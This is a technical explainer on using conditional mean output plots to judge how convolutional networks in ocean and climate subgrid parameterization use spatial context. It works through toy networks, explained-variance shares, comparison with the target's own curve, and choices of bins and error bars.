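# Conditional mean output plots and what they show about a neural network's use of spatial context

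## Networks that read maps, and what it means to use an input

A conditional mean output plot graphs a trained neural network's average output against the value of one of its inputs. To draw one, a researcher runs the network on many samples, bins the outputs by the value of the chosen input, and plots the average of each bin as a curve. Researchers whose networks take maps or images as input use these curves to work out which maps a network relies on and how far from the point of interest the relevant values lie. But "relies on" has more than one meaning, and readers can easily mistake a curve that bears on one meaning for evidence about another.

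### From several maps to one value per grid point

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional networks, which take in maps and output a map. Bodner (2023), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Parameterizing Ocean Submesoscale Buoyancy Fluxes*, trained one on nine maps of the upper ocean. The maps share a grid, and each is an input channel. They show how sharply buoyancy changes from place to place, the Coriolis parameter (a measure of the Earth's rotation that varies with latitude), the depth of the well-mixed top layer, the heat flux and wind stress at the surface, the depth of the turbulent boundary layer, and the strain, vorticity and divergence of the currents. The network outputs a map that estimates the vertical buoyancy flux at every grid point. This flux is roughly the rate at which light water rises and heavy water sinks.

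A convolutional layer computes each value of its output from a small window of the maps it receives. With nine channels, a 3×3 window holds 81 numbers. The layer multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and then usually replaces a negative sum with zero. Without that last step, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum. The window then moves one grid point along, and the layer repeats the calculation with the same weights. Each set of weights produces one intermediate map, and a layer has many sets, so nine maps may become a hundred or more. The next layer combines these in the same way, and so on until the last layer outputs a single map. Training adjusts the weights to bring that map close to known answers.

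The layers also limit how far away an input can be and still affect the output. Along one row of the grid, a network with two 3×3 layers computes its output at column 0 from the intermediate values at columns −1, 0 and 1. The intermediate value at column −1 comes from the inputs at columns −2, −1 and 0, and the one at column 1 comes from the inputs at columns 0, 1 and 2. So only inputs from columns −2 to 2 can affect the output. The same holds vertically, which makes a 5×5 window. A third 3×3 layer would make it 7×7.

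A network's stencil is the set of grid points that its design allows to affect one output value. If every layer moves its window one point at a time, the stencil's width is 1 plus k − 1 for each layer of width k. Bodner's network has one 5×5 layer and seven 3×3 layers, so its stencil is 1 + 4 + 14 = 19 points wide. Gultekin, Subel and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Deep Learning Parameterizations for Ocean Subgrid Eddy Forcing*, used two 5×5 layers and six 3×3 layers on their finest grid, which gives 21. Layers that skip grid points widen the stencil faster, and *Size Matters* (2021) gives a formula that covers them too.

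Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) call the stencil the receptive field. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) used "effective receptive field" for the 5×5 and 7×7 windows computed above, but since *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) the term has meant the part of the stencil, often a small part, to which the output is measurably sensitive.

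Spatial context means the input values at grid points other than the one whose output the network is predicting. There are usually many of these values. A 21×21 stencil with three channels, for example, holds 1,323 values, only three of them at the centre. Even the small network in *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure* (Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna, 2026), which takes three velocity gradients on a 3×3 stencil, has 24 context values among its 27 inputs.

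The distance a stencil covers depends on the grid spacing as well as the number of grid points. Gultekin and colleagues shrank their layers as they coarsened the grid, so their stencil covers 8.4° of latitude both at a spacing of 0.4°, where it is 21 points wide, and at 1.2°, where it is 7 points wide.

### Subgrid parameterization

Most of the evidence on how such networks use context comes from climate modelling. A climate model divides the ocean and atmosphere into cells. Its equations leave out processes smaller than a cell, but these still affect the larger flow. Ocean eddies 10 to 100 km across, for example, are about the size of the cells in current global models. A subgrid parameterization is a formula or network that estimates the effect of such processes from the quantities the model does resolve. It is needed because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages.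 Suppose a coarse cell covers two fine cells, one where water of buoyancy +1 rises at speed 1 and one where water of buoyancy −1 sinks at speed 1. The average velocity and average buoyancy are both zero, so a coarse model that multiplies them gets no flux. But the flux in each fine cell is 1, so the average flux is also 1, and the parameterization has to supply the difference.

*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (Zanna, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers obtain the training data. They run a simulation fine enough to resolve the process, smooth its output and average it onto a coarse grid, and calculate the missing term directly. The coarse maps are the network's inputs, and the missing term is its target. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) follows much the same procedure for atmospheric convection, averaging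 the output onto the same grid as the climate model that will run the network.

The size of the stencil matters in practice. Climate models split their grid among many processors, which exchange only a narrow border of data. Zanna and colleagues report that a sea-ice network with a 9×9 stencil, which its developers chose to match that border, slowed the model by only 0.3%. Coasts are a worse problem. An N×N stencil can contain 2 to the power N² different patterns of land and water. That is 512 for a 3×3 stencil, but 2 to the power 441 for a 21×21 one, which is too many for any training set to cover. Modellers would therefore like to know if most of a wide stencil contributes nothing to the prediction.

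### Three meanings of "use"

"Does the network use this input?" can mean three different things. The first is whether the trained network's output changes when someone changes that input and leaves the others as they are. The second is whether predictions would get worse if the input were unavailable. The most direct test of that is ablation, which means retraining the network without the input. The third does not depend on any particular network, and is whether the input carries information about the target, so that knowing the input allows a better guess.

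Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, similarly distinguish three objects of an importance analysis: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, or the process that generated the data. The two divisions match only roughly, since one can also measure a loss of accuracy on a single fitted model by scrambling an input without retraining. In both, a result about one object need not hold for another.

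Two lines are enough to pull the answers apart. The data come from Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*:

Target: Y = X₁, with a second input X₂ = X₁ + a little noise.
Network: output = X₁.

X₂ is an excellent predictor of Y, but changing X₂ does not affect the network's output, and retraining the network without X₂ does not make its predictions worse. Small changes to the set-up produce other combinations of these three properties.

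| Data and network | Input | Does the output change with it? | Does retraining without it cost accuracy? | Is it informative by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁; X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁; output is X₁ | X₂ | No | No | Yes |
| Y = X₁; X₂ is an exact copy of X₁; output is the average of the two | X₂ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Y = 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads; output is exact | Either coin | Yes | Yes | No |
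| Y is unrelated to X₁; X₂ is an exact copy of X₁; output is X₁ − X₂ | X₁ | Yes | No | No |

The phrase "carries information" is ambiguous. In the coin example, knowing one coin leaves the target at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it. Ewald and colleagues therefore separate the information an input has on its own from the information it adds to the other inputs, and they point out that no single importance score can measure both.

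In the last row the output is zero on every sample because the two inputs never differ. The output would change only if someone changed one input without the other, which never happens in the data. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as using the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) frames the disagreement as a choice between asking what happens if we force an input to a value and asking what to expect when we observe that value. The answers can differ greatly when inputs are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer forcing because they argue that observing confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that forcing tests a model on combinations of inputs that do not occur.

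Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. A method based on forcing gave body mass index no credit, which is correct for an input absent from the model. A method based on observing gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with the inputs the model did have. Neither result was an error. Someone who wants to know how to change the model's output needs the first method, while someone studying mortality may well prefer the second. Conditional mean output plots are based on observing, since they are drawn without changing any inputs.

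The disagreement also occurs in real parameterizations. Retraining Bodner's ocean network without one input channel at a time identified strain as the most important input, while ranking the inputs by the output's derivatives put mixed layer depth first.

### Why the inputs are correlated

Forcing an input to a value and observing it at that value would give the same average output if the inputs were independent, but inputs in maps hardly ever are. An eddy 100 km across covers several neighbouring points of a 25 km grid, so a point inside a warm eddy mostly has warm neighbours. Currents and mixing also smooth out sharp contrasts over short distances. *A comparison of stochastic and deterministic downscaling in eddy resolving ocean modelling* (2022) plotted how the correlation between a central point in the Lakshadweep Sea and the points around it fell with distance, and fitted bell-shaped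 curves to the values. The values lay close to the curve at short range and scattered further out.

Preparing the data also adds correlation that has no physical cause. When a row of independent fine-grid values is averaged in windows of ten, the averages of two windows that share eight values have a correlation of 0.8. The Gaussian filters that Gultekin and colleagues used as one of their smoothing methods overlap in this way because they extend past the edges of a coarse cell.

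Different channels at the same point tend to be related too. Bodner expected mixed layer depth, boundary layer depth, heat flux and wind stress to be correlated because they all relate to surface conditions, and found that they were. Strain, vorticity and divergence are different combinations of the same four velocity derivatives. A table of correlations can miss a close relationship between channels. For example, in a current that flows east and changes speed only from south to north, the strain magnitude equals the absolute value of the vorticity, but the correlation between the two channels is zero if positive and negative vorticity are equally common and equally strong.

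One input channel may even contain most of the information in another. The network in *Disentangling Internal Tides from Balanced Motions with Deep Learning* (Wang, Uncu and colleagues, 2025) takes sea surface height, velocity and temperature as inputs. The paper cites earlier work in which a network estimated vorticity, strain and divergence from height alone.

### A running example

In a small artificial case, we can check an interpretation of a curve against a known formula. Let C be the value of one channel at the centre of the stencil and N the value of the same channel at a neighbouring point. Both are standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and their correlation is 0.8. One way to generate them is to draw C and an independent standard normal E, then set N = 0.8C + 0.6E. Let Z be the value of a second channel at the centre, also standard normal and independent of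 both C and N.

The scaling is realistic, since Bodner subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation before training. The bell curve is a simplification, since a strain magnitude, for example, cannot be negative. But it has a precedent in *Assessing submesoscale sea surface height signals from the SWOT mission* (2025), which works with satellite measurements and models sea surface height as a normal field whose correlations depend only on distance.

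Four toy networks take these inputs:

- "Neighbour only" outputs N.
- "Difference" outputs C − N.
- "Balanced" outputs N − 0.8C.
- "Product" outputs C × Z.

A single 3×3 layer can reproduce the first three exactly, with all but one or two weights at zero, provided it doesn't set negative sums to zero. "Difference" is the least artificial of them. Zanna and colleagues note that convolutional networks often learn something close to a spatial gradient, which on a grid is a difference between nearby points. The 0.8 in "balanced" was chosen to match the correlation between C and N. "Product" needs more layers and the zeroing step, and even then a network only approximates it, but products are common in this field. A buoyancy flux, for example, is a velocity times a buoyancy.

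## The conditional mean of the output: definition and comparison with the data

The toy network "difference" outputs C − N. To find the height of its curve at C = 1, we collect the samples in which C is close to 1. Suppose there are three, with C equal to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and N equal to 0.3, 1.5 and 0.6. The outputs are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.5, and their average, 0.2, is the height of the curve. Repeating this at other values of C gives the rest of the curve.

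### Definition and estimate

Let X stand for all the input values in the stencil, Xⱼ for the one input chosen for the horizontal axis, and f for the trained network. The conditional mean curve is

m(x) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = x]

where E means an average and the vertical bar means "among samples in which". Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, give this definition and a simple estimate to go with it:

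estimate of m(x) = (sum of the outputs over samples with Xⱼ near x) ÷ (number of those samples)

They call the estimate crude because analysts more often use a smoother that gives the nearest samples the most weight. Binning is the version with adjacent, non-overlapping neighbourhoods. Choosing the bin width is a separate problem.

For a network that outputs maps, every grid point of every snapshot is a sample. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so we can pair the output at each point with the chosen channel's value there. A hundred maps of 200 by 200 points give four million pairs, though neighbouring pairs are far from independent. Xⱼ is usually the central value of a channel, but the definition also works for a value at another position, such as three columns to the east.

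If the grid boxes differ in size, the average should weight each output by the area of its box. On a latitude–longitude grid, a box at 60° covers half the area of a box at the equator, so an unweighted average would give each square kilometre at 60° twice the influence of one at the equator.

Apley and Zhu illustrate the estimate with 200 points scattered tightly around the line X₂ = X₁. To find the curve's height at X₁ = 0.3, one averages the outputs for the points in a thin strip around 0.3, nearly all of which also have X₂ close to 0.3. The network never processes a combination that does not occur in the data, such as X₁ = 0.3 with X₂ = 0.9. But X₂ changes along with X₁, so the curve combines the effects of both. Apley and Zhu compare this to the bias in a regression that omits a relevant variable, and they conclude that the curve is of little use for isolating the effect of one input.

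"Difference" is a case in point. Since N = 0.8C + 0.6E, and E averages zero whatever C is, the average of N among samples with C = c is 0.8c. The average output is then c − 0.8c, so

m(c) = 0.2c

If C rose by 1 and N stayed the same, the output would rise by 1. The curve rises by only 0.2, because in the data a higher C usually comes with a higher N, which the network subtracts.

So Apley and Zhu are right about that use of the curve. But the curve also gives the network's exact average output when the chosen input has a given value, and that average matters when we compare the network with data.

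### M plots, marginal plots and partial dependence

Apley and Zhu call the graph of m an M plot, or marginal plot. A marginal distribution is the distribution of some variables when we ignore the rest. An M plot for X₁ depends only on the joint distribution of the output and X₁, which is marginal because it ignores X₂.

"Marginal plot" can also mean a partial dependence plot. The gbm package, which fits a type of decision-tree model in the programming language R, uses the name this way. Apley and Zhu presume this is because partial dependence averages over the marginal distribution of X₂, ignoring its relationship with X₁. For "difference", partial dependence gives a line with slope 1 instead of 0.2, so it is worth checking which method produced a "marginal plot" in a paper.

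"Individual conditional expectation" plots are also easy to confuse with this curve. Despite the name, they vary the chosen input while holding the others fixed at particular values. "Conditional mean" is the safest term, and it is the term oceanographers use.

### The explained share

In the three samples at the start of this section, the average was 0.2 but the outputs ranged from −0.5 to 0.6. A curve by itself gives no idea of this scatter. To measure it, suppose someone has to guess the network's output from Xⱼ alone, and we score the guess by its squared error. For any guess g(Xⱼ),

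E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]

Expanding the square on the left also produces a term 2E[(f − m)(m − g)], which is zero because, among samples with the same value of Xⱼ, m − g is constant and f − m averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess, and the second is zero if g = m, so the conditional mean is the best possible guess.

The same argument applies to any quantity predicted with squared error. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) applies it to networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. The paper notes that the error left by the best prediction is the average conditional variance, the scatter that remains among samples with the same known values, and that predicting from a summary of those values can't reduce this error. A single input is a summary of the whole stencil, so the same limit applies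 here.

If the guess g is just the overall average output, the equation above becomes

Var(f) = Var(m) + E[Var(f | Xⱼ)]

The total variance of the output is the variance of the curve's height plus the average variance around the curve. The explained share is the first part as a fraction of the total:

explained share = Var(m) ÷ Var(f)

It is 1 if Xⱼ determines the output completely and 0 if the curve is flat.

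For "difference", the output given C = c is c − (0.8c + 0.6E) = 0.2c − 0.6E. Its conditional variance is 0.6² = 0.36 at every c. The conditional mean, 0.2c, has variance 0.2² = 0.04 because C has variance 1. These add up to a total variance of 0.4. A direct calculation gives the same total, since C and N each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so Var(C − N) = 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. The explained share is 0.04 ÷ 0.4 = 10%.

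So C accounts for only 10% of the variation in the network's output, even though the output is just C minus N. By symmetry, N also accounts for 10%. Together they account for all of it, so the shares of separate inputs need not add up to their joint share.

For a fixed network, the share also depends on the data. If the correlation between C and N is r, the slope of the curve is 1 − r and the explained share is (1 − r)/2. C accounts for 50% of the variance if the inputs are independent, but only 2.5% if their correlation is 0.95. Neighbouring values are usually more strongly correlated on a finer grid, so the same subtraction would produce a flatter curve.

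The explained share equals the squared correlation between the input and the output when the curve is a straight line, and is larger when the curve bends. In the eastward current discussed earlier, for example, strain equals the absolute value of vorticity, but the two can be uncorrelated. If a network outputs that strain, its conditional mean given vorticity is a V-shaped curve with no scatter around it, so the explained share is 100%.

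### The target's own curve

The data also have a conditional mean curve, E[Y | Xⱼ = x], where Y is the target, such as the buoyancy flux calculated from a fine simulation. A researcher can estimate this curve by averaging the targets instead of the outputs, using the same samples and bins. The two curves can then go on one plot.

The two curves coincide if the network has learned everything its inputs can offer about the average target. To see why, define the regression function as E[Y | X], the average target among samples that share all their input values, and suppose that the network's output equals it. Now take the samples in one bin and group them so that every sample in a group has identical inputs. Suppose there are two groups, one of 30 samples whose targets average 2 and one of 10 samples whose targets average 6. The network outputs 2 for every sample in the first group and 6 for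 every sample in the second. Its average output in the bin is (30 × 2 + 10 × 6) ÷ 40 = 3, which is also the average target. The same holds for any number of groups, and in symbols it reads

E[f(X) | Xⱼ = x] = E[ E[Y | X] | Xⱼ = x ] = E[Y | Xⱼ = x]

The second equality is the law of total expectation. It applies because Xⱼ is one of the inputs in X.

A wiggle or steep slope in the network's curve may therefore come entirely from the data. A researcher who sees the output rise with strain needs to check how the target varies with strain before drawing conclusions about the network.

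The converse does not hold, since the curves can match when the network is far from the regression function. Suppose the target is Y = C − N, and compare three networks:

| Network's output | Conditional mean given C = c | Explained share of C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C − N | 0.2c | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2C | 0.2c | 100% | 0.36 |
| 0.25N | 0.2c | 64% | 0.56 |

All three outputs match the target's curve exactly, though one uses both the centre and the neighbour, one uses only the centre, and one uses only the neighbour. The output 0.25N predicts the target so poorly that a constant output of zero would do better, with a mean squared error of 0.4. Agreement between the curves is therefore a fairly weak test of fidelity to the data, and it can't show whether the network used spatial context.

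The explained shares do differ, and are worth comparing with the target's. Here C accounts for 10% of the target's variance, so a network for which C accounts for 100% of the output's variance must be leaving something out. In real data, the share can also be higher than the target's even for a good network, because part of the target's variation may be unpredictable from any of the inputs. A good network will not reproduce that part, so its output has a smaller total variance than the target, which raises the explained share of every input.

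### What a gap between the curves means

If the curves differ, subtracting one from the other gives

m(x) − E[Y | Xⱼ = x] = E[f(X) − Y | Xⱼ = x]

which is the network's average error at that value of the input. If the network's curve falls below the target's at high strain, the network underestimates the target on average where strain is high. Errors in opposite directions cancel, which is how 0.25N gets a gap of zero everywhere in spite of its large errors. Plotting the mean squared error in each bin would expose them.

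A gap is stronger evidence than a match because, apart from sampling noise, it proves that some other function of the same inputs has a lower mean squared error than the network. The gap depends only on Xⱼ, which the network already takes as an input, so subtracting it from the output lowers the error without any new information. For example, suppose the target is still C − N and the network outputs C − 1.1N, which has a mean squared error of 0.01. The network's curve is 0.12c instead of 0.2c, a gap of −0.08c. Adding 0.08C to the output removes the gap and cuts the error to 0.0036.

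Not every network is trained on squared error. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the conditional median, as *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* notes. Suppose that for certain input values the flux is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the tenth time. The mean is 1 and the median is 0. A network trained perfectly on absolute error would output 0, so its curve would still lie below the target's.

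The variable on the horizontal axis also has to be one of the inputs, or something that can be calculated from them. Bodner's network takes strain as an input, so its outputs can be sorted by strain and compared with the data. *Reconstruction of Surface Kinematics from Sea Surface Height Using Neural Networks* (Xiao, Balwada and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to estimate strain, vorticity and divergence from sea surface height. If someone sorted the strain estimates by the true strain, even those from the best possible network would probably be too high on average where strain is weak and too low where it is strong.

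The simplest case of this problem arises when samples are sorted by the target itself. Let the target be the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variances. Among samples where the target is 2, the predictable part averages 1, so a perfect network outputs 1 on average. In the plot, the network would appear to seriously underestimate extremes, even though no function of the available inputs could have a lower mean squared error.

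### Conditional averages in oceanography

Oceanographers also use conditional means to analyse simulated flows without a neural network. Verma (2019) used them in *The submesoscale, the finescale and their interaction at a mixed layer front* to study a simulated front, a sharp boundary between lighter and heavier water. Water sank only in thin filaments and where these met the eddies, while it rose over broad areas inside the eddies. The conditional means showed that these structures tended to carry heavier water down and lighter water up, which restores the layering of light water over heavy.

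Balwada, Xiao and colleagues (2021) give a more detailed example in *Vertical Fluxes Conditioned on Vorticity and Strain Reveal Submesoscale Ventilation*. They studied which parts of the flow carry dissolved substances from the surface into the deep ocean. They simulated an idealized stretch of the Antarctic Circumpolar Current, 2,000 km on each side and 3 km deep, at grid spacings of 20, 5 and 1 km. A dye-like tracer entered at the surface.

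Maps of the tracer's vertical flux are hard to interpret because the flux at individual points is around a hundred times larger than the regional average, with upward and downward values mostly cancelling. Fast waves also dominate a snapshot of the vertical velocity. Balwada and colleagues therefore grouped the grid points into bins by both surface vorticity and surface strain, then took an area-weighted average in each bin. This averaged out most of the waves and showed the pattern of rising and sinking water, even when they used only a single snapshot.

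In the notation above, the result is the target's conditional mean given two inputs. Strain and vorticity together distinguish features that either one alone would mix. For example, small cyclones have strong vorticity and weak strain, while fronts have strain at least as large as their vorticity. In the 1 km simulation, the water sank on average in most bins where strain exceeded vorticity.

A bin with a high conditional mean may still contribute little to the total, because it may contain few data points. Balwada and colleagues calculated each bin's contribution by multiplying its mean flux by its share of the area. They found that the rarest combinations of vorticity and strain, which covered less than 5% of the area, carried about 20% of the eddy flux, the part of the flux due to departures from the average tracer concentration. The flux there was therefore at least four times the average.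 A larger set of rare combinations covered 20% of the area and carried more than 55% of the eddy flux. The researchers associate these combinations with small-scale features, particularly fronts.

The explained share is weighted similarly, since Var(m) is the average squared distance of the curve from its overall mean, with each bin weighted by its number of samples (or its area). A curve that is flat in the middle and steep at both ends can look dramatic but account for little of the output's variance if few samples fall at the ends.

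Balwada and colleagues also found that the mean flux was upward in many bins, even though the tracer was moving downward overall. A concentration can't be negative, so rising water always carries some tracer up. They therefore split the concentration into its horizontal average and the departure from it. Vertical velocity times the average concentration produced most of the pattern in the conditional means but contributed almost nothing to the total flux, since the rising and sinking water nearly balanced. After they removed this term, the remaining flux was downward in almost every bin and strongest in the smallest fronts.

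A network trained on the full flux and one trained on the eddy flux would have very different conditional mean plots, even though the two targets add up to nearly the same total. The difference would come from the choice of target and would not show how either network processes its inputs.

Balwada and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in sorting fluxes at a depth of 100 m by vorticity and strain at the surface. Small features fade with depth, so some of the structures that carry the flux at 100 m may have little connection with the surface values above them.

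### Comparisons of networks with data in two recent papers

A conditional mean plot requires only the inputs, outputs and targets that a researcher already has after testing a network. Two recent ocean papers nevertheless use other methods to compare networks with the data.

Yaradoddi, Wang and Serghine (2026), in *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity*, trained a network to estimate currents from sea surface height, sea surface temperature and wind stress. They used the vorticity–strain plane from the 2021 study, but plotted how often each combination occurs in the simulation and in the network's output, and did not report the average output per bin. The network reproduced the shape of the distribution but made it too narrow. Vorticity, as a multiple of the Coriolis parameter, had a standard deviation of 0.240 in the network's output and 0.266 in the simulation. Strain exceeded half the Coriolis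 parameter at 3.7% of points in the output and 5.8% in the simulation.

Yaradoddi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to smoothing of the sharpest fronts, but some narrowing is unavoidable. The variance of the target is the variance of the regression function plus the variance that the inputs can't predict, so even a perfect network's output varies less than the data. For such a network, the ratio of the two standard deviations equals the correlation between output and target. The vorticity correlation in the paper is 0.93, which would imply an output standard deviation of about 0.248. By this estimate, around 70% of the narrowing is expected from a well-calibrated network with that correlation. This expected narrowing would not appear as an error in a comparison of conditional means sorted by one of the network's inputs.

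The same paper gives a reason to choose the comparison samples carefully. When the authors split the data at random, 96% of the patches used for checking had a training patch from the same place one hour earlier or later. One network's error on that split was 0.0138 m/s. The error was 0.0646 m/s when a network with the same settings was trained on an earlier period and tested on a later one. If the comparison samples are nearly the same as the training samples, a close match between the network's curve and the target's is poor evidence that the network has learned the relationship.

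In the second paper, *Design and implementation of a data-driven parameterization for mesoscale thickness fluxes* (2025), Balwada, Perezhogin and colleagues treat the ocean as two stacked layers and use a neural network to estimate how much water the unresolved eddies carry sideways within each. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 48 units, and takes gradients of velocity and ocean-layer thickness as inputs. They trained it on simulations of a channel and of a pair of wind-driven gyres, and evaluated it with maps, correlations and R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. The paper has no plot of the average output against an input.

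Balwada, Perezhogin and colleagues averaged the predicted and true fluxes at each grid point over periods of up to 256 days, then recomputed R² and the correlation. Each time average is also a conditional mean, conditioned on location instead of an input value, and random errors cancel in it as they do in a bin. For a network that used only the gradients at the central point, R² fell as the averaging period grew, while the correlation stayed the same. They infer that the pattern of its predictions was about right but the amplitude was off. For networks with 3×3 and 5×5 stencils, neither score changed much.

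An error in amplitude should also appear in a conditional mean plot, as a curve that is too steep or too flat. But the two kinds of average are not interchangeable. Location was not among the inputs, so a network could be unbiased at every value of its inputs and still have persistent errors at particular places. These networks were also trained on absolute error, so training did not aim exactly to match the conditional means. That may not matter much in practice, since switching between absolute and squared error made only a small difference to skill in the paper's tests.

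The paper also tested the Gent–McWilliams scheme, the standard formula for the effect of these eddies since the 1990s. At individual points and times the scheme had very little skill, with R² and correlation usually below 0.2. But in the channel simulation its correlation with the time-averaged flux rose to 0.5, which according to the paper is the highest it could get, because the scheme predicts only one of the flux's two components. So in a real ocean problem, as with 0.25N in the table, a formula can follow the averages well and still predict individual values poorly.

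## Choosing bins and hiding the sparse ones

We could calculate the curve for the toy network "difference" from a formula. With real maps, a researcher has to estimate it from a limited number of pixels, and some input values are far more common than others. A bin in the middle of the plot may contain thousands of pixels, while a bin at the end may contain only one. The bin edges, the error bars and the rule for hiding sparse bins can therefore change what a reader concludes.

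### The procedure

1. Pool the samples. Decide which regions, dates and grid points to include, run the network on them, and pair each output with the chosen channel's value at the same point. Balwada and colleagues, for example, left out the strips beside the northern and southern walls of their simulated channel, where the flow is unrealistic.
2. Choose the bin edges. Use the same edges for the network's outputs and for the targets.
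3. Count the samples in each bin.
4. Average the outputs in each bin.
5. Compute an error bar for each average.
6. Leave out the bins that hold too few samples for a reliable average. This is called masking.
7. Plot the averages with their error bars, and put a histogram of the counts underneath on the same horizontal axis.

The formula in Apley and Zhu differs slightly at step 4. It requires running the network again with the chosen input set to exactly x in every sample near x, whereas ordinary binning uses the existing outputs. The results are nearly the same in narrow bins, but the formula can produce combinations of inputs that never occurred when the bins are wide.

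### How wide the bins should be

Wide bins blur a curved relation. In the eastward current discussed earlier, strain equals the absolute value of vorticity, so the curve is a V with its point at zero. A bin from −0.5 to 0.5 covers parts of both arms. If the vorticities are spread evenly across the bin, the average strain is 0.25, although the strain at zero vorticity is 0. With a bin from −0.05 to 0.05, the average is 0.025.

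Narrow bins hold fewer pixels, so their averages are noisier, but wide bins can hide the shape of the data. *Optimal Data-Based Binning for Histograms* illustrates this trade-off for plain counts. On one data set, its method chose 14 bins. Ten bins lost some of the shape and 20 added bumps that were probably due to chance, though other numbers close to 14 would also have been reasonable. The method can also detect data that has been rounded too coarsely. Rounding is worth checking for in stored maps, because bins narrower than the rounding step will alternate between full and empty.

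Economists call a plot of binned averages a binscatter. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, criticise the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins and work out how the best number depends on the data. A rough version of the calculation is short. Suppose that the curve has slope β, that the outputs in a bin have standard deviation s, and that bins of width h cover a range R. If we treat the curve as flat within each bin, the average squared error is about

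β²h²/12 + s²R/(nh)

where n is the total number of independent samples. The first term is the blurring, which grows with h, and the second is the noise, which shrinks with it. The sum is smallest when h³ = 6s²R/(nβ²). "Difference" has β = 0.2 and s = 0.6. With 100,000 independent pixels and a range from −3 to 3, the best width is about 0.15, or 40 bins.

Since h³ is proportional to 1/n, the best number of bins grows as the cube root of n, so it only doubles when there is eight times as much data. Cattaneo and colleagues also find this rate in the general case. If the researcher fits a sloping line within each bin instead of a flat average, the best number grows more slowly, as the fifth root of n.

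The number of bins to use also depends on the question being tested. In a simulated example with 1,000 samples, Cattaneo and colleagues used 50 bins to test whether the curve was a straight line, 11 to test whether it fell throughout, and 5 to test whether it was concave.

### Equal widths or equal counts

Equal-width bins divide the horizontal axis evenly. Equal-count bins, or quantile bins, each hold the same number of samples, so they are narrow where data are plentiful and wide where data are scarce. The software described in *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) uses equal counts by default and offers equal widths as an option. *PDF modeling of turbulent flows on unstructured grids* (2010) also makes the counts as even as possible, so that the averages have similar statistical errors. Accumulated local effects curves usually use quantile bins too.

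Equal-count bins lose detail at the extremes. If we sort the 100,000 pixels into ten such bins by C, the last bin runs from 1.28 to the largest value, probably about 4.3. Its average is precise because it holds 10,000 pixels, but most of those pixels have C below 2.

This average is also easy to plot in the wrong place. Cattaneo and colleagues report that researchers usually put the dot at the centre of the bin. Here the centre is about 2.8, where the true curve for "difference" has a height of 0.56. But the average C in the bin is only 1.76, so the average output is 0.35. A dot at the centre would lie well below the true curve, and the plotted curve would seem to level off at high C. Plotting each dot at the average input value of its bin fixes this if the true curve is straight, and mostly fixes it if the curve bends gently.

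Equal-count bins work well for questions about typical conditions. Equal-width bins are better for questions about strong fronts or other extremes, although some of them will contain very few samples. The rest of this section uses bins 0.1 wide, centred at multiples of 0.1, so "the bin at 3" means values from 2.95 to 3.05.

### Error bars when neighbouring pixels are alike

If a bin holds n independent outputs with standard deviation s, their sum has variance ns². The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is ns²/n² = s²/n, and its standard error is

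standard error = s/√n

An error bar of two standard errors on each side contains the true mean about 95% of the time, unless n is small. The formula requires independent samples. *Recovering turbulent velocity statistics from noisy integral-field spectroscopy* (2026), which averages pixels in maps of gas velocity, likewise states that the variance should fall as 1/n if the noise is uncorrelated from pixel to pixel.

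For "difference", s is 0.6 in every bin. The expected counts come from the bell curve:

| Bin | Expected pixels | Mean output | Standard error if pixels are independent | Standard error if 25 pixels count as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,989 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2,420 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 44 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | – | – |

The last column is often more accurate. An eddy five pixels across covers roughly 25 pixels with similar inputs and network outputs. If those 25 pixels count as only one independent pixel, the standard error is √25 = 5 times larger. In the bin at 3, the mean of 0.6 is then 1.3 standard errors from zero instead of 6.6, which is no longer convincing evidence that the average output there is positive. With 4,000 independent samples instead of 100,000, the best bin width also rises from 0.15 to 0.43, which leaves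 about 14 bins.

One remedy is to replace n with an effective sample size. Let ρ be the average correlation between two pixels in the same bin, after subtracting the bin's mean. Then

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, 44 pixels count as about 8 independent ones, and 4,000 count as about 10. Adding more pixels can't raise this above 10 unless they come from new eddies or dates, which would lower ρ.

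ρ is hard to estimate because weak correlations over long distances add up. For example, adjacent outputs in a large map might have a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation at a distance of d pixels is 0.8 to the power d², then in an average over the whole map, about 14 pixels count as one independent pixel. If it is 0.8 to the power d, which falls off more slowly, the number is about 126.

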